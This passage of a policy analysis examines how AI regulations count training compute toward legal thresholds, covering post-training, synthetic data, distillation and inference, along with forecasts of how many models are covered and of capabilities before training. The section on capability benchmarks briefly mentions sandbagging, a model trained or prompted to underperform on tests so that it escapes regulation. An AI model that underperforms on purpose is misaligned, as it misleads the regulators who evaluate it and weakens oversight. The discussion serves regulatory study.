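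These definitions differ from the European one in three ways besides the level of the threshold. They have no equivalent of "prior to deployment", so a modification after release plainly counts. They also include integer operations, as the law firm Davis Polk notes for New York, while the EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. This difference would matter if developers moved much of their training to integer arithmetic. Finally, they mention reinforcement learning but not the generation of synthetic data. The computation a model uses to produce its attempts during reinforcement learning presumably counts, since it is part of that training. But a developer could argue that a synthetic dataset prepared months earlier is an input to training, like text from the internet, so the computation used to generate it doesn't count.

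### The case for counting pre-training only

Heim and Koessler recommended leaving post-training compute out of the count, even though they knew post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They gave three reasons. First, scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, describe pre-training compute, so there was no empirical basis for a threshold on the cumulative total. Second, fine-tuning added little to that total. It usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the most they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model. Third, developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times. Requiring a new measurement for each version, and perhaps a new report and evaluation, would be very burdensome and would bring far more companies under the rules.

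The argument about size has become weaker. Outside estimates already put post-training at about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's total compute, and developers have continued to expand reinforcement learning. Counting only pre-training would miss a growing share of the computation and give developers near the threshold a reason to move work to later stages.

The point about scaling laws is still sound, because no scaling law shows that 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning adds as much ability as 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training. But this is a weak reason to leave reinforcement learning out of the count, because the estimates for reasoning models suggest that it can add far more ability per FLOP than pre-training. If it does, leaving it out understates its contribution even more than counting the two equally would.

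Repeated measurement is a serious problem for companies that adapt someone else's model, since they may not know its original compute. The problem is much smaller for the original developer, which already pays for the chips and so only has to add each new run to a total. Under the EU guidelines, all the versions the developer makes are the same model, and a model above the threshold doesn't need to be classified again after each round of fine-tuning. The Commission has a separate rule for changes made by other companies, based on a third of the original model's compute.

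Pre-training compute does have an advantage for a regulator who wants an early answer, because developers fix it first, while the amount of reinforcement learning may depend on how well the early runs go. Heim and Koessler also thought that the exact counting method mattered little, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, counting an item that adds 30% to the total changes the date on which a developer first crosses the threshold by about two months.

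### The case for counting by default

Lennart Heim also co-wrote the four-author Joint Research Centre study, which recommends the opposite starting point. He may not have changed his mind, since the study includes a note that not every author agrees with every claim. The study also had a different purpose. Heim and Koessler asked what a good threshold would measure, while Erben and colleagues worked out how to apply a law that already used the word "cumulative".

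Erben and colleagues argue mainly that nobody can predict how developers will train models in a few years. If a law lists the techniques that count, regulators have to update it whenever a new technique appears. Erben and colleagues therefore include computation unless there is a clear reason to leave it out. They reject an exemption for safety training because techniques that make a model safer often also make it more capable, and developers would have to distinguish between the two. They propose three rules.

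#### Default inclusion

When a technique's status is unclear, the computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning meet the second condition, because they reflect what the model can do at that moment and would be much less useful for training another model. The games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself meet it for the same reason.

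Preference training shows how the rule divides a single stage. For Tülu 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers collected prompts, had several models answer them, and used another model to rate the answers. Anyone could use these materials to train a different model, so under the rule the computation behind them doesn't count. The developers then took the model as it was before this stage and calculated how probable it found each answer. These probabilities are useful only for training that particular model, so they do count. They cost two operations per parameter for each token, and the training itself cost six:

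8 × 405 billion parameters × 150 million tokens ≈ 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about 0.001% of the 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the original model, and it raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

When a developer fine-tunes some of a model's parameters and freezes the rest, each frozen parameter still adds about four operations per token to the count, instead of the usual six. The program skips only the two operations that would calculate how to change that parameter.

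#### Two estimates

The developer estimates the total computation twice, once from the model's parameters and training tokens and once from the hardware, and reports both figures. The regulator then uses their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is about 1.18 times the lower one. For Olmo 3 32B, estimates of 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁴ give about 1.2 × 10²⁴. An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, but at these ratios the results differ by only about 1%.

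The second estimate is also a check on the first. Hardware records normally include all the computation, so if the second estimate is much higher, the developer may have left something out of the first.

#### The 20% exemption

Developers don't need to track minor operations in detail if together they use less than 20% of total training compute. Erben and colleagues chose this figure because it roughly matches the error that remains after averaging the two estimates. A regulator can still ask a developer to count a particular technique if it is concerned about the risk.

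This exemption undercuts the case for counting by default. By Epoch AI's estimate, reinforcement learning made up only about 17% of R1-Zero's combined training compute, so the stage that contributed most to the model's reasoning could have escaped detailed tracking. Erben and colleagues recognise that techniques that use little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, so they let the regulator ask for the missing figures. But the regulator would first need to know that such a technique had been used.

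### Where the Commission departs from the study

The European Commission adopted the study's principle of including computation by default, but few of its details. The Commission requires one estimate, whereas the study recommends two, and it has no 20% exemption. Its 30% margin allows for error in the total but, unlike the exemption, does not let a developer leave out a known item.

The study and the guidelines also treat combined models differently. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, giving 10²⁵, because they expect the combination to draw on existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. Under the guidelines, the developer adds up the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which gives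 10²⁶. For models merged by averaging their parameters, Erben and colleagues come closer to the Commission's approach, counting a shared base model once and adding the compute used to train each version separately.

The largest disagreement is over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would not count the computation used to generate it if other developers could reuse the data. They compare such data to text written by people, which a company can store, sell or use for several models, and whose production nobody tries to measure in FLOP. They also doubt that anyone could measure the computation reliably. Detecting synthetic text in a dataset is difficult, as is identifying the model that wrote it. The builders of UltraFeedback, a dataset for preference training, used 17 models, many of them commercial models whose compute is undisclosed. The same finished example can also take very different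 amounts of computation to produce, depending on whether the developer keeps one sample in ten or one in a hundred.

The Commission had less freedom, because recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The study acknowledges that this conflicts with its recommendation. Excluding synthetic data generation would also make the threshold easier to avoid. A developer can improve a model by training it on more text or by using the same compute to produce and select better text. If only training compute counted, developers could stay below the threshold by using more of their compute to improve the data.

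As a compromise, the Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data if the data is private but not if it is public, since developers may be unable to distinguish public synthetic text from other text on the internet. Two developers can therefore train identical models on identical data, and only the one that kept its data private has to count that computation. A developer just above the threshold might fall below it by publishing its dataset. The rule is also hard to apply to purchased data, because the exemption covers only publicly accessible data and the buyer may not know how much computation the seller used or how many samples it threw away.

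### A worked count

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens, some of them private synthetic data that took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate. The developer then uses 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning, including generating the model's own attempts. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), pre-training takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹³, or 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table gives all amounts in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP appears as 10.

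| Method of counting | Pre-training | Synthetic data | Reinforcement learning | Total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler | 7.8 | Not counted | Not counted | 7.8 | No |
| Erben and colleagues, default inclusion | 7.8 | Not counted | 1.5 | 9.3 | No |
| European Commission | 7.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 | Yes |
| European Commission, if the data is public | 7.8 | Not counted | 1.5 | 9.3 | No |

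The model crosses the threshold only if the developer counts both the reinforcement learning and the synthetic data. The result can even depend on whether the developer counts discarded samples. If a model of the same size generated the data, 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP would produce about 5 trillion tokens. If the developer kept one token in ten and counted only the computation for those, the synthetic data would contribute 0.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total would fall to 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold.

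#### The effect of the 30% margin

The Commission's total is 3% above the threshold, but the permitted error is 30%. If the reported estimate is 1.03 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.34 × 10²⁵. If the true figure is 1.03 × 10²⁵, an estimate as low as 7.9 × 10²⁴ would be within the margin, since 7.9 × 1.3 is about 10.3. A developer who made that estimate in good faith would not have to notify the Commission at the start.

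More generally, a model whose true compute is between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on the estimate. The estimate must reflect the developer's best judgement, so the developer cannot simply choose the most convenient figure in that range. It must also keep comparing the estimate with actual compute use during training. If it notifies the Commission, it reports the compute to two significant figures. In this case that is 1.0 × 10²⁵, so readers can no longer tell from the reported figure that the model is above the threshold.

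#### The effect of the 20% exemption

On the count that Erben and colleagues recommend, reinforcement learning makes up 1.5 of 9.3 (in units of 10²⁴), or 16%. The developer could therefore leave it out of its detailed tracking, reducing the tracked total to 7.8, the same as counting pre-training only. If the Commission had adopted the exemption alongside its own rule on synthetic data, synthetic data and reinforcement learning together would make up 2.5 of 10.3, or 24%, which is too much to leave out. But the developer could leave out either one alone. The total would be 9.3 without synthetic data and 8.8 without reinforcement learning, so the model would fall below the threshold either way unless the regulator asked for the missing item.

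The study's averaging rule could reverse this result. If the hardware estimate were 1.4 times the formula's 9.3 × 10²⁴, the geometric mean of the two would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the model would cross the threshold. If both estimates left out reinforcement learning, the same ratio would give a mean of about 9.2 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

#### The same model under American law

This model is far below the American threshold of 10²⁶, but the same problem would arise for a model that used ten times as much computation for every item. Its total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶ if the synthetic data counts and 9.3 × 10²⁵ if it doesn't. California and New York both include reinforcement learning in the total. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so whether those laws applied to the larger model's developer would depend on how a court read it.

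## What do post-training gains do to a threshold set in training compute?

Better post-training lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute. If a legal threshold stays fixed, models with the abilities that worried legislators will eventually appear below it. Counting post-training compute, as the EU does, helps only a little as long as post-training adds a lot of ability with little compute.

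### The arithmetic of a fixed threshold

Suppose a regulator's concern begins at the ability a model would have after 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training and nothing else. Let G be the compute-equivalent gain from post-training, measured against pre-training compute. A developer can then reach that ability with

C = 10²⁶ / G

Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute without post-training. If post-training has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 10, the developer needs only 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold should be set there. If later methods raise the factor to 30, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough. A model trained with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then have the ability, but its developer would not have to report it because its training compute would be only about a third of the threshold.

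| Value of post-training (G) | Compute needed for the ability of concern | Threshold of 10²⁵ | Threshold of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁶ | Low enough | Low enough |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | Just low enough | Low enough |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Too high | Low enough |
| 100 | 10²⁴ | Too high | Just low enough |
| 300 | 3.3 × 10²³ | Too high | Too high |

A cumulative count barely changes this. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and another 10% on reasoning training, which Epoch AI thinks is probably the most OpenAI spent on o1 relative to GPT-4o. The total is 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU threshold. On doctoral-level science questions, o1's gain was equivalent to about a ninefold increase in pre-training compute. With the same gain, the developer's model would answer such questions as well as one pre-trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold.

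G also varies between tasks, so a regulator has to decide which ability it is worried about before it can work out where to set the threshold.

### The safety buffer

Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the compute count but consider it when choosing the threshold. They want regulators to look at finished products such as ChatGPT rather than the pre-trained models inside them. On this view, a threshold of 10²⁵ makes sense if the regulator has concluded that products built on GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra need oversight, and 10²⁶ makes sense if it thinks no existing product is worrying, even with every enhancement available at the time. Because enhancements will improve, the regulator could also lower the threshold by "an order of magnitude or so" as a safety buffer.

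In the example above, a tenfold buffer moves the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴, which is low enough for any gain up to 100. How long that lasts depends on how fast the gain grows. If G is multiplied by g every year, a buffer of size B lasts for

t = log B / log g

years. A tenfold buffer lasts 3.3 years if the gain doubles annually, 2.1 years if it triples, and one year if it grows tenfold.

Too few estimates have been published to give a reliable value for g, but o1 suggests that a buffer can disappear quickly. GPT-4o had already been through ordinary post-training, so o1's ninefold gain came on top of whatever a regulator would have allowed for in early 2024. If the regulator had allowed for a factor of 10, the total would now be 90, leaving almost none of the buffer. OpenAI introduced o1 in the same year that Heim and Koessler published their proposal. However, the ninefold figure is very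 uncertain and comes from one benchmark. On creative writing, where reasoning models improved little, most of the buffer would remain.

Heim and Koessler thought better post-training enhancements were unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training, partly because some enhancements work better on larger models. The o1 estimate is consistent with that, since it is a factor of nine, just under one order of magnitude. But their prediction is about how models rank against each other, while the buffer is meant to keep models below the threshold from reaching a fixed level of ability. If every developer gains a factor of nine, the ranking stays the same, but models that used to be safely below the threshold can now do what the regulator was worried about.

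A buffer also brings many more models under the rules. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted the models in Epoch AI's database of notable systems. By the end of 2023, 4 had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 with more than 10²⁴ and 54 with more than 10²³. Lowering a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP tenfold would therefore have almost quintupled the number of models covered, and lowering it tenfold again would have nearly tripled that number. The true increases were probably larger, because the database leaves out many lesser-known models.

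### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025, although by Epoch AI's outside estimate it took less training compute.

A regulator that had set its threshold just below GPT-4.5's compute, to cover the best model of the day, might have missed the better model that followed within months. The EU threshold is lower, so it is less exposed to this problem. If both models are above the threshold, it doesn't matter to the regulator that the better one used less compute. This becomes a practical problem only as the threshold moves closer to the compute of the largest training runs.

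The GPT-5 case counts against Heim and Koessler's expectation that post-training would leave the ranking of models mostly intact, although GPT-5 did not skip several generations. It also bears on a scenario that Erben and colleagues warn about, in which developers stop training larger base models and keep improving existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. Capability would then rise while total compute hardly changed, and no threshold would help, because one low enough to cover the improved models would also cover many ordinary ones. Erben and colleagues say this would invalidate compute-based governance entirely, but they saw no sign of it and pointed to the continued growth of training compute. That growth shows that developers still find large runs worthwhile, but the run with the most compute doesn't necessarily produce the most capable model, and apparently didn't in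 the case of GPT-5.

However, OpenAI scaled up post-training in this case, and post-training uses a lot of compute once it is scaled up far enough. Suppose pre-training takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reasoning training adds 10%, for a total of 3.3 × 10²⁵. If the developer makes reasoning training ten times larger, the total is 6 × 10²⁵, and after another tenfold increase it is 3.3 × 10²⁶. By then the increase is clear in a cumulative count, but a count of pre-training alone would still be 3 × 10²⁵. The gap between compute and capability is therefore widest when a method is new and uses little compute, which is also when regulators know least about it.

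### Distillation

Distillation opens the same gap, because the count for the smaller "student" model leaves out the compute used to train its larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would yield a student trained with 3 × 10²⁴, below every general threshold in force. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, and its ratio may not carry over to models that write code or plan experiments. But distillation is common. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

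Unlike a new training method, distillation requires a stronger model, the teacher, to exist already. If the teacher is above the threshold and in the same jurisdiction, the regulator should have its test results and can make a fair guess about the student's capabilities. The gap is more serious if the teacher belongs to a foreign company, or if the developer keeps the teacher in-house and publishes the student for anyone to download.

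### Inference compute

A user can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try many times. No count of training compute can include this. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example of a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make repeated attempts or reason at length. The paper also cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who listed four ways to build a frontier model below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute, which is the only one of the four that needs no further training.

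Ansari's survey, dated September 2026, found no regime in which the computation used for inference brings a model under the rules. It covers only the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and a non-statutory British code. It leaves out the American state laws, but the definition that California and New York now share also concerns only the computation used to train or modify a model. Once a model is above the EU threshold, however, its developer has to assess risks throughout the model's life, including those that come from longer reasoning.

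Erben and colleagues would exclude inference from a threshold aimed at developers, except where it forms part of training, because customers decide how much of it to use. This division works less well when the developer sells the longer reasoning. For example, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o's scores with those of o1-high, a setting that uses more inference compute.

Still, it is unclear what an inference threshold would measure. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a 10,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and a hundred attempts at a question take 2 × 10¹⁷. At a hundred attempts each, 50 million questions would use 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit on total inference compute would therefore mostly reflect how popular a service is. A limit per question would come closer to measuring ability, but someone would have to monitor individual requests. That raises privacy problems,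 and nobody could monitor a model running on a private computer.

Tools widen the gap further, and they need hardly any computation. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did much better with tools than without them, with the same training compute.

### How many models each threshold covers

The points so far are reasons to lower the threshold, but the growing number of large models is a reason to raise it. Kumar and Manning report that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 had used more than 10²⁶. They also forecast how these numbers would grow through the end of 2028.

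They started from the world's total AI computation, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They chose that rate as a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a forecast of chip supply, and 6.3-fold, from past training runs, setting the weights by judgement. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of training compute. A thousand simulations with varying assumptions produced the following totals, with 90% prediction intervals in brackets.

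| End of year | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the actual numbers fell within their intervals every time. This is a fairly weak test, because they had fitted the method to data from those same years. Their totals also don't equal the number of models under EU rules. Some companies will sell their models only in China, for example, and some of the models generate images and may not count as general-purpose, but companies that modify existing models could add to the number.

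Other forecasts are much less precise. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP for three dates up to August 2026, and their intervals run from 25 to 2,007.

### 10²⁵ or 10²⁶

Erben and colleagues advise the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a regulator with limited staff should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that even a 10²⁶ threshold will cover more than 20 models by the end of 2026, though that total includes models that newer ones have overtaken. Erben and colleagues expect the threshold to keep rising in line with training compute, which grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have to rise tenfold about every 18 months.

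Raising the threshold tenfold does the opposite of adding a tenfold safety buffer. If post-training improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP applies only to models at least as capable as 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training alone would make them. If the factor is 90, the figure is 9 × 10²⁷. Erben and colleagues accept this because they want the threshold to identify the leaders rather than track a fixed level of ability. They would use other means to deal with capabilities that spread to smaller models.

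The choice depends mainly on what the threshold is for. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as targeting the leading models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models and gives no date for the comparison, which suggests a group that changes as the technology advances. This reading favours a higher threshold. It is less convincing for safety, because a model that could help someone attack a power grid in 2025 doesn't become harmless when a better one appears in 2027. It may become less dangerous if defences improve, but training compute doesn't measure that.

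The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal instrument that lets it amend certain details of a law. The AI Act requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Heim and Koessler think the hardware reason may rest on a misunderstanding. More efficient hardware lets more companies reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but it doesn't change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

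Governments have pressed for an increase since 2025. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision, together with a way for developers to contest their classification. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities, based on an internal note. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months. Ansari gives 10²⁵ as the threshold still in force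 in September 2026.

The Commission has begun to use its enforcement powers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October 2026 it was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI, saying that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts. Neither point resolves the objection about the threshold, because a model below it is usually not subject to the life-cycle duties for systemic risk unless the Commission designates it.

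### Proposed repairs

#### Thresholds that move

A legislator could set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example at one-tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning forecast that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with intervals from 6 to 35. The regulator's workload would be much steadier than under a fixed threshold.

The main objection is that such a threshold rises with the largest run, while better post-training reduces the compute needed for a dangerous ability. In the earlier example, the model with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP starts at a third of the threshold and falls to about a thirtieth 18 months later. Erben and colleagues add that developers would find it hard to plan, and that a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose about its own runs.

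One proposal is for a standing body of experts to assess the threshold continuously, with formal reviews twice a year. This would let the regulator react to a new training method, but a developer could face new duties halfway through a project. Epoch AI doubts that adjusting the threshold is enough. Regulators could revise it periodically if pre-training were simply becoming more efficient, but several new methods are in use at once, and researchers don't know how much ability each one adds or how they interact. The experts would therefore have little basis for setting a new threshold.

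#### Designation by the Commission

The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is meant for those that are more dangerous than their compute suggests. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the AI Act, include the number of parameters, the amount and quality of the data, the model's capabilities, and its number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Erben and colleagues use this power to argue for a higher threshold, since the Commission could still designate a dangerous smaller model individually.

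The Commission must find a model below the threshold before it can designate it as posing systemic risk. Developers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold, in principle before training, but have no such duty for models below it. Evidence about a model's capabilities and users also exists only once the model does, and by then people may have downloaded it. The internal note reported by LexisNexis listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks the Commission would put off in 2026. If the EU raises the threshold, the system will depend more on the Commission's power to designate models below it.

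#### Capability benchmarks

A regulator could drop the compute proxy and classify models by their test scores. The Joint Research Centre published a separate study of this approach, *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, in the same collection as Erben and colleagues' report. Erben and colleagues describe one way to do it. A regulator would give each model many different benchmarks and combine the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. A combined score is harder to manipulate than a single benchmark, and it reflects post-training because the tester examines the finished model.

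Benchmark scores capture post-training gains only if the tester gets the best out of the model. A developer that wants to avoid regulation could train or prompt its model to underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and might test a different version from the one it sells. Benchmarks also can't replace compute as the trigger for early notification, because they need a trained model. And if the scores are combined, a model with an average overall score could still be exceptionally good at the one thing that worries the regulator.

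"Effective compute" is a compromise between the two measures. It multiplies a model's training compute by its gain in efficiency over a reference model. With a gain of 30, the model with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have an effective compute of 1.02 × 10²⁶, above a threshold of 10²⁶. But the regulator needs to know the gain, which depends on the benchmark and on when in development the model is tested. Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which benchmark or stage to use, and advised regulators not to use the measure yet. They thought it better suited to companies' internal decisions about when to test a new checkpoint.

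#### Rules on companies

The last proposal is to regulate the developer instead of the model. Epoch AI mentions it as a way to avoid arguments about which computation counts, and Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for it, calling it entity-based regulation. If a company's duties depend on its size or its spending on AI, it can't avoid them by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning, or by distilling a large model into a small one. The rules could also cover its internal models and its security practices, which aren't tied to any single training run.

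A legislator would still have to define which companies the rule covers. If the criterion is spending, many of the same accounting questions arise. Erben and colleagues raise this problem for thresholds based on a model's training cost, where it is unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

The more serious objection is that small companies can also build capable models. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, assuming an optimistic price and excluding staff and experiments. At that rate, the compute for the 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP model would cost about $2.4 million. A company could afford that and still be far too small for a rule aimed at the largest developers.

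## Can a model's later capability be known before training ends?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to notify regulators before training, when there is no model to test. Developers can estimate the training compute well enough at that point, but capability is harder to forecast. Researchers can predict training loss accurately, average scores across many tests less accurately, and individual abilities poorly, especially those that no smaller model has shown.

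### What a developer reports before training

Article 52 of the Act sets the two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission. According to Recital 112, notification is required this early because large training runs take considerable planning and developers allocate the chips in advance. Under the Commission's guidelines, the notification should give the compute estimate and explain how the developer arrived at it. The guidelines don't list test results among the required contents.

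A developer that contests the classification at this stage also has to forecast the model's capability, for example from trends in smaller models. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use. The developer's arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model is among the most advanced. The Commission compares the model with the leading models at the time of notification.

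If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end as soon as it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse the decision. A forecast that is too low could therefore exempt a powerful model from these duties until someone discovers the error. Erben and colleagues expect developers to struggle to make this case before the model exists, although developers could compare its design with those of existing models.

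Erben and colleagues recommend three reports: one when the developer has allocated the compute, a more detailed one when training is complete, and another when the model is final. Their study is inconsistent about the timing of the first. In its summary, the text gives one to three weeks before the final pre-training run as the point when developers typically know enough to report, but the recommendation gives three to four weeks. The difference matters to a regulator that wants to act before training starts, because if a developer becomes certain one week ahead and uses the full two weeks allowed, the notification arrives a week into the run.

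Either date is early enough for a regulator that only needs to prepare its tests, because the training run takes months. But Erben and colleagues warn that the first report may have limited value for judging risk. It would describe the chips, their expected efficiency and the training schedule. These details would help the regulator check the compute estimate but would be of little use for predicting what the model will be able to do.

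### From loss to test scores

Developers plan large runs with scaling laws fitted to the results of smaller runs. A common form for the training loss is

L(C) = E + k / C^α

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The developer estimates E, k and α from small models. If α is 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the loss above E. This relationship holds well enough for developers to commit large budgets on the strength of it.

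Test scores follow the loss less closely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on some tasks improves steadily as models grow, while on others it levels off or gets worse. The usual method, fitting an S-shaped curve, predicted accuracy with an average error of 3.56% across 66 tasks. A neural network reduced the error to 1.99% by learning from the past scores of publicly available models and from their loss on individual tokens. These average errors are small, but the error on a single task could still be large. For example, errors of 60 points on one task and 1.1 points on each of the other 65 would average 1.99 points.

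Some benchmarks are also much less predictable than others. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a range for each score that should contain the true value 95% of the time, and nearly all the observed scores fell within their ranges. The ranges were narrow except on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and GPQA, the science test on which Epoch AI estimated o1's ninefold gain. Those ranges were wide mainly because of real variation between models, not error in fitting the curve, so adding more models to the data would not narrow them much.

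*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. Its method predicts accuracy directly from pre-training compute, without first predicting the loss. On several popular benchmarks, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law when the number of training tokens per parameter stayed fixed.

Forecasts also depend on how much compute the trial models use. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) withheld the results of the model trained with the most compute and predicted them from models trained with less. The forecasts were useful if some of these models were within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. With only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted curve became unreliable. A useful forecast for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need a trial model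 trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of the compute. The paper tested one set of models on one benchmark, so the factor of 100 may not hold elsewhere.

### Abilities that small models do not show

All these methods work by extending a trend. But on some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size or amount of training, and then begin to improve, which researchers call emergence. A developer whose trial models all score at chance can't tell from those scores whether the full model will succeed.

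Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some warning. When they fine-tuned models on a task, the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more fine-tuning examples moved that point earlier still. They measured this shift at several amounts of data and then worked backwards to estimate when an ordinary model would succeed with only a few examples in its prompt. They described the score on a task as

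score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the score at chance, and A is how quickly the score rises once the loss drops below E, the point of emergence. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + c

In a made-up case with α equal to 1, the ability appears at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and at 2.0 after fine-tuning on 500. Each tenfold reduction in data lowers that loss by 0.2, so with five examples in the prompt, the model should begin to succeed at a loss of 1.6.

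Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They used only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model to predict when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would begin to succeed. On all four benchmarks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true loss. A nat is a unit of loss, and a model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower gives the correct next token about 10% more probability. The researchers then removed the most advanced checkpoints to test how early the method would work.

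The table shows how far ahead each forecast was made, measured as the compute of the first model with the ability divided by the compute of the best model used for the forecast. The last column converts this ratio into a rough date in a hypothetical 100-day run, assuming that compute accumulates evenly and the ability appears on the final day.

| Benchmark | Lead in compute | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
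| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 4.3 times | Day 23 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | Day 26 |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | Day 43 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | Day 53 |

A warning on day 23 would be valuable, but a developer couldn't know in advance whether a new ability would behave like MMLU or like CommonsenseQA. Snell and colleagues also note that OpenAI had predicted scores for a model trained with 1,000 times more compute than the models used to make the prediction, though only for abilities that the smaller models already showed.

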